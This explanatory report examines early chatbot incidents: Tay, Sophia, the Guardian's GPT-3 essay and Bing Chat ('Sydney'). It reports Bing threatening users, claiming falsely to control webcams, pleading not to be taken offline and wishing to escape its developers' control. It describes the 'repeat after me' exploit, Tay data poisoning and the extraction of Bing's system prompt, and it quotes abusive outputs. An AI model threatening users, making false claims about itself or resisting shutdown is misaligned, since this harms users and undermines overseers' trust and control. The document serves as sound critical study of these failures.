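# Threats and Claims of Superiority by Early Chatbots, from Tay to Bing's Sydney

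## Which episodes are meant, and how do chatbots produce text?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with people in writing or speech. Between 2016 and 2023 several chatbots that companies had opened to the public produced racist abuse, threats against their own users, or talk of ruling and destroying humanity. Four episodes account for most of the discussion:

- 23 March 2016: Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter, and withdrew it within 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist abuse.
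- March 2016: Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, showed its humanoid robot Sophia in public for the first time, and in a filmed interview that month the robot answered a question from its maker, David Hanson, with the words that it would destroy humans.
- 8 September 2020: The Guardian ran an opinion piece that its editors had put together from outputs of GPT-3, a text-producing system from the company OpenAI, and one passage announced that the supposed author would be unable to avoid destroying humankind.
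- February 2023: Microsoft gave a first group of users access to Bing Chat, a chatbot for its search engine that ran on OpenAI's technology, and within days several of them had received threats from it.

Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for Bing Chat. Users got the chatbot to disclose the name in the first days after its release, and people still use it for the character that appeared in the stranger conversations.

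Two less famous outputs belong with these. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a test version of the Bing chatbot. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) later quoted the line "I am perfect and superior" from that thread. Terms.Law (2022), a personal website, published an interview with GPT-3 that contains the sentence "I believe that AI should take over the world." The evidence for each output is one user's copy of the text.

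### Four kinds of statement

The outputs commonly called "threats" fall into at least four kinds, and evidence about one kind is poor evidence about another.

Almost all of Tay's notorious posts were abuse of human groups, including women and Jews. These posts repeated some people's contempt for other people and didn't claim that machines are superior to humans, so Tay is a bad example of an AI turning on humanity, though it is often used as one. Bing Chat seems to have produced much less of this abuse. Its hidden instructions were to decline jokes that could hurt a group, and Fortune (2023) reported that it told a journalist it had refused such jokes. This is weak evidence, since the chatbot had no record of its conversations with other people. The safeguard was also narrow. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft’s take on AI-powered search struggles with accuracy*, the children of a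 PCWorld journalist asked the chatbot for "cultural nicknames" and got a list that included ethnic slurs.

Threats against particular users came mainly from Bing Chat. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* describes messages to Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that included "I can expose you, I can ruin you". The messages then disappeared from the chat window, but Lazar had a screen recording. Bing Chat also described Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had published its hidden instructions, as a potential threat. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk because Bing Chat could search the web and write in a chat window but had no means of carrying out most of what it described.

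Other episodes involve claims about the machine's own power or infallibility. When a reporter for Digital Trends' *‘I want to be human.’* asked Bing Chat why it could not accept correction, it answered, "I am perfect, because I do not make any mistakes." *Bing Unbound*, a newsletter roundup, quotes an exchange with The Verge in which the chatbot claimed to have controlled its developers' webcams. Unlike threats, these are factual claims that someone can check. Digital Trends had just caught the chatbot in several errors, and TIME found that the chatbot offered no evidence for the webcam story.

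The last kind is the claim that AI should rule or replace humans. In this report, an AI-supremacist statement is a chatbot's claim that AI is superior to humans, should rule them or may dispose of them. The GPT-3 interview of 2022 is the clearest case. The Guardian piece fits less well than its reputation suggests. The passage reproduced in a Sky News Australia report in the AI Incident Database predicts the destruction of humankind and blames humans who will program machines to pursue "misguided human goals". Sophia's line announces destruction without claiming it would be right.

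Bing Chat is harder to classify. Its best-known lines of this sort, such as "I want to be powerful", came in a conversation with Kevin Roose of The New York Times, after Roose had raised the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the hidden part of a person. The passages that The Forward quotes include wishes to escape the developers' control and to destroy things, but no argument that machines should govern people. The November 2022 line about being "perfect and superior" comes closer, but the text around it is about one user's feedback, and the line could equally be a boast about never being wrong.

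| Kind of statement | Main episodes | What the outputs contained |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of human groups | Tay | Racist and sexist posts, Holocaust denial |
| Threats against a particular user | Bing Chat | Talk of exposing, hacking or reporting a named person |
| Claims of the machine's own power or infallibility | Bing Chat, including the test version of November 2022 | Control of webcams; freedom from error |
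| Claims that AI should rule or replace humans | GPT-3 in 2022; less squarely, Sophia and GPT-3 in 2020 | AI taking over the world; the destruction of humans |

The table leaves out some of the behavior that made Bing Chat famous. The chatbot told Roose it loved him, and it pleaded with the Digital Trends reporter not to let Microsoft take it offline. It also insulted individual users. O'Brien's Associated Press story *Is Bing too belligerent?* mentions remarks about users' looks and comparisons to Hitler. These episodes matter for judging how unstable the chatbot was, but much less for judging whether it expressed any view about humans and machines.

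### Three ways a machine can come to produce such a line

A person may have written the line a chatbot delivers. Quartz reported that people had supplied Sophia's lines when the robot appeared on television or before the United Nations. Ben Goertzel, then the chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, described one set-up in which the robot recited text that staff had loaded beforehand, and another in which software chose among replies that staff had written. The company's page, *Sophia*, describes a mixture of generated words and words by a team of writers. Neither account identifies the set-up behind Sophia's 2016 line. A line written by a person is evidence about the writer, or about what the writer thought an audience would enjoy.

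The program may have only repeated the line after a user typed it, or it may have learned it from users, in which case it will later produce abuse for people who did not ask for it. Tay is the standard case. Fortune (2016) reported Microsoft's statement at the launch that it had trained Tay on public data and that conversations with users would make Tay smarter and tailor its speech to each of them. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes both repetition and learning in Tay, which first parroted users and then produced posts of its own.

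A chatbot's line may also have come from a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which writes by making that prediction over and over. GPT-3 is a language model, and Bing Chat ran on one. When a line is produced this way, nobody wrote it, a user didn't necessarily teach it to the chatbot, and it may not appear anywhere in the model's training text.

These routes can combine. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) pointed out that people wrote the opening of the Guardian piece, which already contained "Many people think I am a threat to humanity", that GPT-3 produced eight continuations, and that editors cut and spliced them. The newspaper did not publish the eight originals in full, so a reader cannot tell how much of the result came from the model.

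### Predicting the next word

*Language & Coding Creativity* describes GPT-3 as built to do "just one thing: predict the next word in a sequence of words." In practice, the unit is often a fragment of a word. The model takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software picks a word, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

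In an invented example, a text describes a reader politely thanking a librarian for finding a book, and breaks off in the middle of her reply, after the words "You are". A model might give "welcome" a probability of 80 per cent as the next word and "wrong" far less than 1 per cent. In a second version, the reader has called the librarian a liar, she has told him to stop wasting her time, and the text breaks off at the same two words. "Welcome" drops to almost nothing, while "wrong" and "rude" become likely. If the software picks "wrong", the next prediction has to continue "You are wrong", and an apology becomes less likely than before. The model is the same in both versions, but its predictions differ because it continues the tone of the preceding text.

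A prompt is the text that a person gives a model to continue. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host explained that GPT-3 tends to continue poetry with more poetry, and a list of questions and answers with more of the same. For the episode, he wrote in the prompt that he was interviewing the artificial intelligence known as GPT-3. A prompt like that makes an AI one of the speakers, and the model fills in what such a speaker would plausibly say. Human writing contains many fictional AIs that want to take over the world.

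A prediction of this kind is often true. Simon Willison (2023), in *Bing*, borrowed an example from the researcher Murray Shanahan, in which a model uses the same operation to complete "The first man on the moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". Willison concluded that language models have no concept of truth. This goes further than the example supports, since predicting factual text accurately may well require something that works like knowledge. But the example does show why a model can write "I controlled the webcams" without having controlled any.

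### From pretraining to a chatbot

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, and it uses a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual word would have scored higher. GPT-3 has 175 billion of these numbers. The result is a base model, which continues any text and has no fixed character, so it can write as a courteous librarian or a murderous robot depending on how the text begins.

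Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how a model behaves. It uses the same small adjustments. A few thousand sample conversations can make a helpful answer far more likely than, say, a list of further questions. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of short essays from the philosophy site Daily Nous, notes that earlier systems usually needed fine-tuning for each task, and that GPT-3 drew attention in 2020 partly because it could do many tasks without it.

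Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people rated higher. In the usual version, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second program learns from their choices to score new answers roughly as they would. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. TIME compares this to training a dog with treats. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT. Willison observed in February 2023 that ChatGPT, in its first months, had produced nothing like Bing Chat's range of strange outputs. RLHF changes how likely a model is to give particular answers but does not delete what it picked up in pretraining, and an unusual prompt can still bring that material out.

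After training, the operator can still steer a model with text alone. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user; Microsoft called its own the "metaprompt". Willison reprinted the one that users extracted from Bing Chat, and Microsoft confirmed that it was genuine. It gave the chatbot its code name and forbade it to reveal the name, asked for responses that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and described the rules as "confidential and permanent". To the model, all of this is more text to continue from, and the wording can resurface in the output. When the chatbot warned von Hagen not to hack it again, it also called its rules "confidential and permanent" in the same reply and repeated parts of the instructions on handling harmful requests almost word for word.

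The context is all the text a model is given to write its next reply. It includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and, in Bing Chat's case, web search results. Because the context included search results, von Hagen's own posts about the chatbot could shape its answer to him. The context has a maximum length, called the context window, and in a very long conversation the earliest text may drop out. Bing Chat also began each new session without the text of the previous one. When a Reddit user asked it to recall their last conversation, it replied that it stored all its conversations, and then displayed an empty box.

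A chatbot's output depends so much on context that a single quotation is a poor guide to what it will produce in general. The chatbot wrote "I want to be human" to the Digital Trends reporter at the end of a long and emotional exchange, but in a separate session it wrote that it had no desire or intention to be human.

A model's persona is the character its replies present, with a name, a tone and apparent aims. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares a language model to a performer in improvised theatre and uses the Roose conversation as its example. Persona drift is movement away from the intended persona during a conversation. It complicates red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave before users do. Microsoft acknowledged in February 2023 that Bing Chat was prone to going off course in sessions of 15 or more questions,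 so testers who stop after five questions will not see this problem.

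## Why did Tay turn abusive within a day?

Microsoft put Tay online on the morning of 23 March 2016, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Its persona was an American woman of about 19 with "zero chill", and its first tweet read "hellooooooo world!!!" According to Tay's official site, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), Microsoft built the bot using mined public data and material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay could tell jokes, share horoscopes, play games and comment on selfies (Neff and Nagy, *Talking to Bots*, 2016).

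### Sixteen hours

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) gives the most detailed timeline of the day, based on tweets and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users of 4chan's politics section, /pol/, opened their first thread about Tay at 11:00 (the blog gives no time zone) and spent the next several hours baiting the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Within five minutes, someone had posted instructions on /pol/.

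Within hours of its launch, Tay was posting that Hitler was right. It signed off just past midnight with the tweet "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx" (Zeus News, 2016). Microsoft staff spent hours deleting the worst tweets and were still deleting them on Thursday morning, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016).

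The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets by Tay, in an article archived in the AI Incident Database. Neff and Nagy give about 93,000 for the end of April, and deleted tweets may explain the difference. Over sixteen hours, 96,000 tweets is an average of 100 a minute.

On 30 March Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during a test. The bot posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and Microsoft took it down again. Microsoft never made Tay public again, but it released a successor, Zo, that December.

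### Which posts were echoes?

The simplest way for users to put their own words on Tay's account was to tell it "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to draw an anti-Semitic remark from Tay, and Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then got the remark by using "repeat after me". Another user had Tay repeat the "fourteen words", a white-supremacist slogan. Posts like these don't show what Tay would have produced unaided. They were also easy to mistake for Tay's own output, because many of the images in the press were screenshots from the trolls, and a screenshot can leave out the command.

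The picture feature had a similar weakness. Tay would circle a face in a photograph and post a message over it, so users sent it pictures of Hitler.

Tay also gave abusive replies without such a command. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was "made up". Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) lists this reply among the worst. When another user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", in what The Verge described as an otherwise unremarkable conversation. A reporter for MIT Technology Review mentioned the singer Taylor Swift in a tweet about Tay's limitations, and Tay replied by accusing Swift of rape.

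According to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, but admitted to not being sure. Tay soon tweeted "Jews did 9/11", repeating the user's claim without the doubt.

Tay could have produced the Gervais sentence without being taught it. *Exploring Possibility Space* says it looked like a typical machine-made sentence. It suggests that the program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and had put them into a stock pattern in which one person learns something from its inventor. With Jesus and religion in the same slots, the result would have passed as harmless. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains the Holocaust reply similarly. The program could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and draw associations from the text it had processed, without knowing anything about the event.

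### Did Tay learn from the people who abused it?

According to most retellings, Tay absorbed the abuse and then produced it unprompted. Microsoft's launch publicity encouraged this reading by promising that conversation would make Tay smarter. On 24 March the company described Tay as a machine learning project and added, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016).

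The idea later entered the security literature. In October 2020, Microsoft and the American research organization MITRE released a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, announced in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). A copy on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page* includes a case called "Tay Poisoning". Poisoning means planting bad examples in the data a system learns from. According to the version reposted by PromptRiskDB, attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's data, and Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent users.

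Microsoft's part in the catalogue makes this account somewhat more credible, but there is little public evidence for its last step. Proving that step would require a phrase that one user taught Tay and that later appeared in a reply to someone else. Exploring Possibility Space at first asserted that this had happened, but withdrew the claim after its author searched for an example and found none. A 2019 retrospective in the AI Incident Database offers the Gervais reply as evidence, but that reply shows only that Tay could combine words, not where it got them.

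In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning specialist Smerity argued instead that Tay was toxic before anyone talked to it because its training text was toxic. One reply that people had found witty was a copy of a tweet from a month earlier. Smerity thought most of the replies that drew attention were near-exact repeats of old tweets, and that Tay may have learned nothing after the launch. This would fit the design Neff and Nagy describe, in which the program searches stored conversations and ranks the possible answers. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine. But Smerity was also guessing from outside, and a few duplicates can't show where tens of thousands of replies came from.

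Both explanations could be true. A program that searches old conversations can add new ones to its store, and the shortened 9/11 claim is roughly what one would expect if Tay did that. The claim could also have come from old tweets, since that conspiracy theory was common online long before 2016. Tay may have learned during the sixteen hours, but this is unproven, and the echoes, which account for many of the worst posts, did not require any learning.

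Tay also had fixed answers on some topics. Ars Technica reported safe, canned replies about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014. One early tweet, "i think i do", seemed to endorse Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, but Tay later sent a series of almost identical replies such as "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post took the later replies as a sign that staff had stepped in during the day, while Exploring Possibility Space attributed them to a built-in rule against trolling. The early tweet favors the Post's reading, although a rule that reacted only to certain spellings could also explain the change. Either way, Tay could detect a topic in a user's message and send a safe reply, and evidently nobody had set it to do so for the Holocaust.

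Microsoft could settle most of these questions, but it declined to give NPR any details of how it had written Tay's algorithm, according to *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). It also never published the training text, the list of topics with fixed replies, or logs that would show whether phrases passed from one user to another. The purpose of "repeat after me" is also unclear. BuzzFeed News described it as a game for users, while Exploring Possibility Space guessed that it was a developers' tool that somebody had forgotten to remove.

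### A "coordinated attack"

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized on 25 March in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", but did not say what the vulnerability was. He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this attack, for which it took full responsibility.

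People on 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, certainly attacked Tay, sharing the trick and encouraging one another to use it. It is less clear whether they coordinated the attack. Walker (2016), writing in Reason magazine, doubted it, and the first hours on /pol/ look more like many people acting on their own. "Vulnerability" is also a generous word if Lee meant the "repeat after me" function, which worked as designed and took three words and no technical skill to use.

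Lee's explanation accounts fairly well for the replies in which Tay echoed users, but not for the reply about Gervais or the one to the MIT Technology Review reporter, who was not attacking Tay.

### Imitation without understanding

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, told TechRepublic that Tay's behavior was understandable because it was copying deliberately offensive users and Microsoft had given it no understanding of what is inappropriate. He compared Tay to Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which began to use profanity after reading Urban Dictionary, the online slang dictionary.

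The explanation that Tay copied people seems to fit more of its posts than the others offered at the time, provided that those people include the ones whose older tweets Microsoft may have collected. The comparison with Watson supports this broader explanation, since Watson learned to swear from a text, without any trolls involved.

Tay's lack of understanding is less convincing as an excuse than as an explanation, because a program can avoid much offensive output without understanding any of it. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, suggested that Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide", or given a stock reply. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. A filter on the user's question would have caught Tay's reply to a question about the Holocaust, "It was made up", but a filter that checked only Tay's words would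 have missed it because none of them is offensive by itself.

### Negligent design

Several critics blamed Microsoft's design choices. Caroline Sinders, a designer, wrote that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw", and that releasing one on Twitter, with its history of harassment, was a large oversight. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate, posted a screenshot of an insult that another user had prompted Tay to produce. Quinn blamed "content neutral algorithms" and argued that designers have failed if they don't ask how their work could hurt someone. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Joanna Bryson (2016) wrote that Microsoft "should have known better" because the state of the art was already better, though she credited the company with owning its mistake.

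Lee defended Microsoft by saying it had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested Tay. But he said the stress tests were meant to make interacting with Tay "a positive experience", which is different from finding out what a hostile user could do. In the LessWrong forum thread *What can we learn from Microsoft's Tay*, one participant argued that nobody could easily have tested in advance how 4chan users would treat the bot. Another answered that Microsoft could have run an internal trial and told its staff to treat Tay as badly as they could. The second argument looks stronger, because the "repeat after me" command was not new. After a reader pointed to the chatroom bots of the 1990s, *Exploring Possibility Space* found the same command in the rules of ALICE, a well-known chatbot of that period.

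Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky make a more general version of the charge in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They define learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Miller and his colleagues argue that such software always has a vulnerability like Tay's because its developers cannot know how it will behave after release, and that developers should expect trouble even when they can't predict its form. They conclude that these developers owe the public more care than makers of ordinary software do, including trials with volunteers in a controlled setting, outside review and close monitoring. They argue that people watching Tay in its first 24 hours would have kept all of the offensive posts from the public.

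At 100 posts a minute and five seconds a post, about nine people working at once could have read each of Tay's posts before it went out. Replies would have been slower, and busy periods would have needed more readers, but Microsoft could easily have afforded it.

The argument about learning software depends on Tay having learned from the public. If Smerity was right that it did not, Tay falls outside the definition. Microsoft's failure would then be the more ordinary one of releasing a fixed program that contained unsuitable text and an echo command anyone could use.

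### Shared agency

Neff and Nagy objected to blaming a single culprit. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, from the two weeks after its launch, and found two main reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim of human nastiness, and others saw it as a threat. Neff and Nagy found neither view satisfying and proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for behavior that arises from people and a program together. Microsoft had designed Tay to seem like a person with opinions, and users acted on their own ideas of what such a bot was for.

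The echoes illustrate this joint causation well, since each needed both a function that repeated text and a person willing to misuse it. But the idea does not help to decide whether learning or bad training data explains the abuse, and Neff and Nagy state that they did not aim to explain why Tay became antisocial. Joint causation does not mean equal blame. Miller and colleagues also hold that developers, trainers and anyone who deploys such a system share responsibility, but they direct most of their demands at the developer. That seems right here, because Microsoft chose the platform, the functions and the filters, and Twitter was known to have hostile users.

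### What XiaoIce did not show

Microsoft had some reason to be confident in Tay, because it had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014 and many people used it. Lee wrote that XiaoIce had some 40 million users. Neff and Nagy, relying on an account by the head of its development team, give 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. XiaoIce told jokes, recited poetry and could carry on a conversation for hundreds of messages, and people turned to it after a breakup or losing a job.

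According to Lee, XiaoIce's success led Microsoft to wonder whether such a bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". The company apparently treated the cultural difference as a question of whether Americans would enjoy the bot. XiaoIce's popularity was decent evidence that they would, but poor evidence about what would happen when thousands of people tried to make a bot abusive, because XiaoIce may never have faced such an attempt.

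Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suggested that Chinese censorship had protected XiaoIce because users feared losing their accounts and censors would delete any messages teaching the bot about the Tiananmen Square massacre. XiaoIce also had its own restrictions. In November 2016, Fortune quoted Microsoft's acknowledgment that it had added "filtering on a range of topics", which the company did not name. Neff and Nagy add that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, which presumably made a prank less rewarding. They overstate the similarity between the bots when they write that "the same code" turned racist in front of Americans, since Tay worked in another language and must have used different text.

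Censorship can't be the whole explanation. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan, where the state does not police online speech as China does, and had seen nothing like Tay there either. More private conversations, better filters or luck may have played a part. Microsoft seems to have assumed that a design that had worked well with mostly friendly users would be safe with hostile ones.

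### Did Tay claim that AI is superior to humans?

None of the Tay posts quoted in the press accounts or by Neff and Nagy makes such a claim. The closest is a tweet that begins "Humans, Trump will not nuke Europe" and includes a promise to "neutralize him with my terrific wall". Like the sign-off tweet, it is addressed to "humans", but it parodies Donald Trump's campaign speeches.

The quoted posts are a tiny share of Tay's more than 90,000, and Microsoft deleted an unknown number, so Tay may have tweeted about machines ruling people. But journalists were looking for the most shocking posts and are unlikely to have ignored a threat to humanity.

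The talk of machines turning on people came from Tay's audience. In Neff and Nagy's sample, users compared the bot to Ultron and Skynet, the murderous AIs in the Avengers and Terminator films. On LessWrong, a participant objected that Tay could not count as an unfriendly AI because it had nothing one could reasonably call goals about the world.

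## Why did Sophia and GPT-3 speak of destroying or ruling people?

In 2011, five years before Tay, a robot made by Hanson Robotics told a television crew that it would keep them in a zoo. The robot was a replica of Philip K. Dick, the American science fiction writer who died in 1982. According to Hanson Robotics' *Philip K Dick*, the company activated the first version in 2005 and used thousands of pages of Dick's journals, letters and published writings to create it. That version disappeared on a flight from Dallas to San Francisco late that year, and in 2011 the company built another with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO.

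Reporters from the American science program NOVA asked the new android about the machine uprising that some people expect. According to Daily Dot, it called the reporter a friend, promised to be nice "even if I evolve into Terminator" and added, "I'll keep you warm and safe in my people-zoo". The line reads as a joke, and Daily Dot thought it sounded like something from one of Dick's novels. Taken literally, it is closer to an AI-supremacist statement than Sophia's line about destroying humans, because it describes a machine keeping people like zoo animals.

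It is unclear how the android produced this reply. *Philip K. Dick Robot Will “Keep You Warm and Safe”*, in Electric Literature, repeats a newspaper's statement that the robot drew on Dick's novels for its answers. But Dick died two years before the first Terminator film came out, so at least part of the reply came from somewhere else. An exhibitor whose table was next to the 2005 android's at a robot competition later recalled on a web forum that it gave some of the same stock answers as the exhibitor's own robot, and that other answers were scripted. This is one person's memory of the earlier machine, which Hanson and his colleagues had presented as autonomous. Still, a prepared answer seems likely, since almost every visitor to a robot laboratory asks whether robots will take over.

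### "OK, I will destroy humans"

In March 2016, CNBC filmed Hanson showing Sophia at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. According to Mic's *Startlingly Creepy and Lifelike Robot Named Sophia Wants to "Destroy All Humans"*, he jokingly asked the robot whether it wanted to destroy humans and added, "please say 'no'". Inverse's *This Humanoid Robot Used SXSW to Gather Data on Humans* gives the reply as "OK, I will destroy humans." CNBC put the robot's supposed wish to destroy humans in the title of its video, and Digital Trends linked the remark to the people zoo.

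Hanson asked what the robot wanted, but it replied "OK, I will," as if accepting an order. A simple program that turns any request into a promise would produce this sentence without any stored opinion about humans. A comedy writer might also have written it, because Hanson's plea for a "no" sets up the punch line. The company's accounts of how Sophia worked do not establish which explanation is correct.

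Other lines from the festival also suggest that a human wrote them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Robot Sophia could be a glimpse into the future* reports that the robot told its audience it hoped to go to school, make art, start a business and have a home and family. Software in 2016 was unlikely to have composed that unaided. Inverse noted that some replies seemed thoughtful while others sounded like the first paragraph of a Wikipedia entry, which suggests that the robot drew on more than one source of text.

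Sophia's "yes" to destroying humans came after the request "please say 'no'", so the system either processed the request wrongly or delivered a line that somebody had prepared. Mic wrote that the answer might sound alarming but really highlighted the robot's intelligence, which seems backwards. The makers' own description is more helpful. Hanson gave health care, therapy, education and customer service as the intended uses, but a later speaker profile at Rhodes House in Oxford also presents Sophia as a "science fiction character", and audiences expect such a character to talk about destroying humans.

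### What the Guardian asked for

Nobody had to write GPT-3's menacing sentence in advance. To explain it, we need to know why it was a likely continuation of the prompt and why somebody chose to print it.

The Guardian essay allows an unusually close look at both because its prompt is public. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, commissioned the piece after reading a bedtime story written by an AI (Tobitt, 2020, *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*). She worked with Liam Porr, a Berkeley computer science student who had already used GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News.

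Hinton and Wagemans reprint the whole prompt in *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*. The first part is the opening of an essay, written as if by a machine, which says that it is Artificial Intelligence and that many people think it is a threat to humanity. It cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race", then says that AI will not destroy humans and adds "Believe me." The second part is an instruction to write about 500 words in simple language on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, with safer roads through self-driving cars as an example. Porr generated eight essays from this prompt, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she considered most thought-provoking.

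The newspaper had asked for reassurance, yet the essay still contained a forecast of destruction. The instruction made comforting sentences likely, but the opening lines had already raised the question of whether machines would destroy people. Some human writing that starts this way goes on to agree with Hawking, and in fiction, a machine that insists on being believed is often lying. GPT-3 at that stage also lacked the later training that made its successors better at following instructions.

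Porr gave Tobitt a similar explanation: a prompt about liberal politics, he said, will probably produce something about high taxes.

### The sentence about destroying humankind

Sky News Australia's *AI attempts to ease fear of robots* (2020) reported that GPT-3 had been reassuring for about 200 words and then "abruptly changed tack". At first, the speaker says it has no desire to harm people and calls eradicating humanity a "useless endeavour". It suspects that its creators might give it that task, but promises to resist and says it would give up its own existence for humankind. It then says it will not be able to avoid destroying humankind, because humans will program it to pursue misguided goals and their mistakes may cause it to "inflict casualties".

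In context, the famous sentence predicts an accident that the speaker doesn't want or claim a right to cause. The reasoning resembles a common argument in writing about AI risk, that a capable system could do great harm by pursuing goals its makers specified badly. GPT-3's training text very probably contained many versions of that argument. It probably also contained reports about earlier chatbots, because a later paragraph of the essay mentions Tay as a reason for humans to be careful.

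The sentence contradicts the promise to resist that comes just before it. The editors may have joined two outputs at that point, or GPT-3 may have produced the contradiction itself. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, the philosopher Shannon Vallor pointed out that another GPT-3 essay, on whether AI can be conscious, reversed its position every few sentences.

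In Mind Matters' *Did GPT-3 Really Write That Guardian Essay Without Human Help?* (2020), Eric Holloway used statistics to look for places where the editors had joined separate GPT-3 outputs. He compared letter frequencies in neighboring stretches of the text and found two sudden jumps, both well after the sentence about destroying humankind. But the editors said they had taken parts from each of the eight outputs, which requires at least seven joins, so the method missed at least five. A change of topic can also shift letter frequencies without any editing. The test therefore cannot show whether GPT-3 moved from self-sacrifice to destruction in a single output.

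The rest of the essay is no more consistent. In one passage, the speaker denies any plot to take over "the human populace". In another, it says humans should go on "hating and fighting each other" while it watches from the background, and in a third it calls for robots to have rights. Hinton and Wagemans, who study argumentation, found something that looked like an argument in nine of the essay's 17 paragraphs. They analyzed five of these closely and judged one acceptable, the claim that a machine that only does what humans program it to do is a servant of humans. They noted that even this does not show that people are safe, because people have reason to fear other people.

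### Who wrote the essay?

The headline was "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The editors described the prompt and the eight outputs in a note below the text. Readers shared the piece more than 46,000 times within days, and many of the first thousand or so comments were complaints about the headline.

Specialists criticized the article more harshly. The Next Web quotes the science writer Martin Robbins, who compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that the spammers had written *Hamlet*. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, called it "an absolute joke" and said that the eight original essays would have been more interesting. TechTalks made the same charge in the title of its article, *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI* (2020). Charlie Beckett, a media professor at the London School of Economics, was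 more favorable and thought the result was a reasonable piece of journalism. But he counted "more human than robot errors", disliked the cliché of scary robots, and found it odd that the newspaper explained the human role only at the end.

The newspaper defended itself by saying it had treated GPT-3 like any other contributor. It wrote in its note that editing the piece was no different from editing human op-eds and took less time than editing many of them, and that it could have run one of the essays whole. Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that a single essay would have hidden how much the outputs varied in style and argument, that publishing all eight would have been too much, and that the published text was representative of GPT-3's best work.

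A follow-up article the next day weakened part of this defense. Citing it, Hinton and Wagemans report that some outputs had ignored the word limit or included random lists from the internet, and that the one output the newspaper then printed in full could not have passed as a normal opinion piece. They call the editors' claims "somewhat exaggerated".

The comparison with human contributors is also flawed. An essay in NYU ITP's magazine expressed doubt that writers usually submit eight versions for an editor to cut up. If a person sent in eight conflicting drafts, the editor could ask which one the author believed. With GPT-3 there was nobody to ask, so the editors' choice of passages determined what "the robot" appeared to think. According to an explainer from RMIT University, readers would be "astonished at how coherent and stylistically consistent" the essay was. Mind Matters overstated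 the editors' role by crediting the coherence entirely to them. They were partly responsible for the order of the paragraphs, but they did not write them, and single paragraphs hold together well enough.

The note disclosed the method, which many people who posted GPT-3 texts online that year failed to do. But the headline was still misleading because it used the words "entire article".

### Other prompts, other speakers

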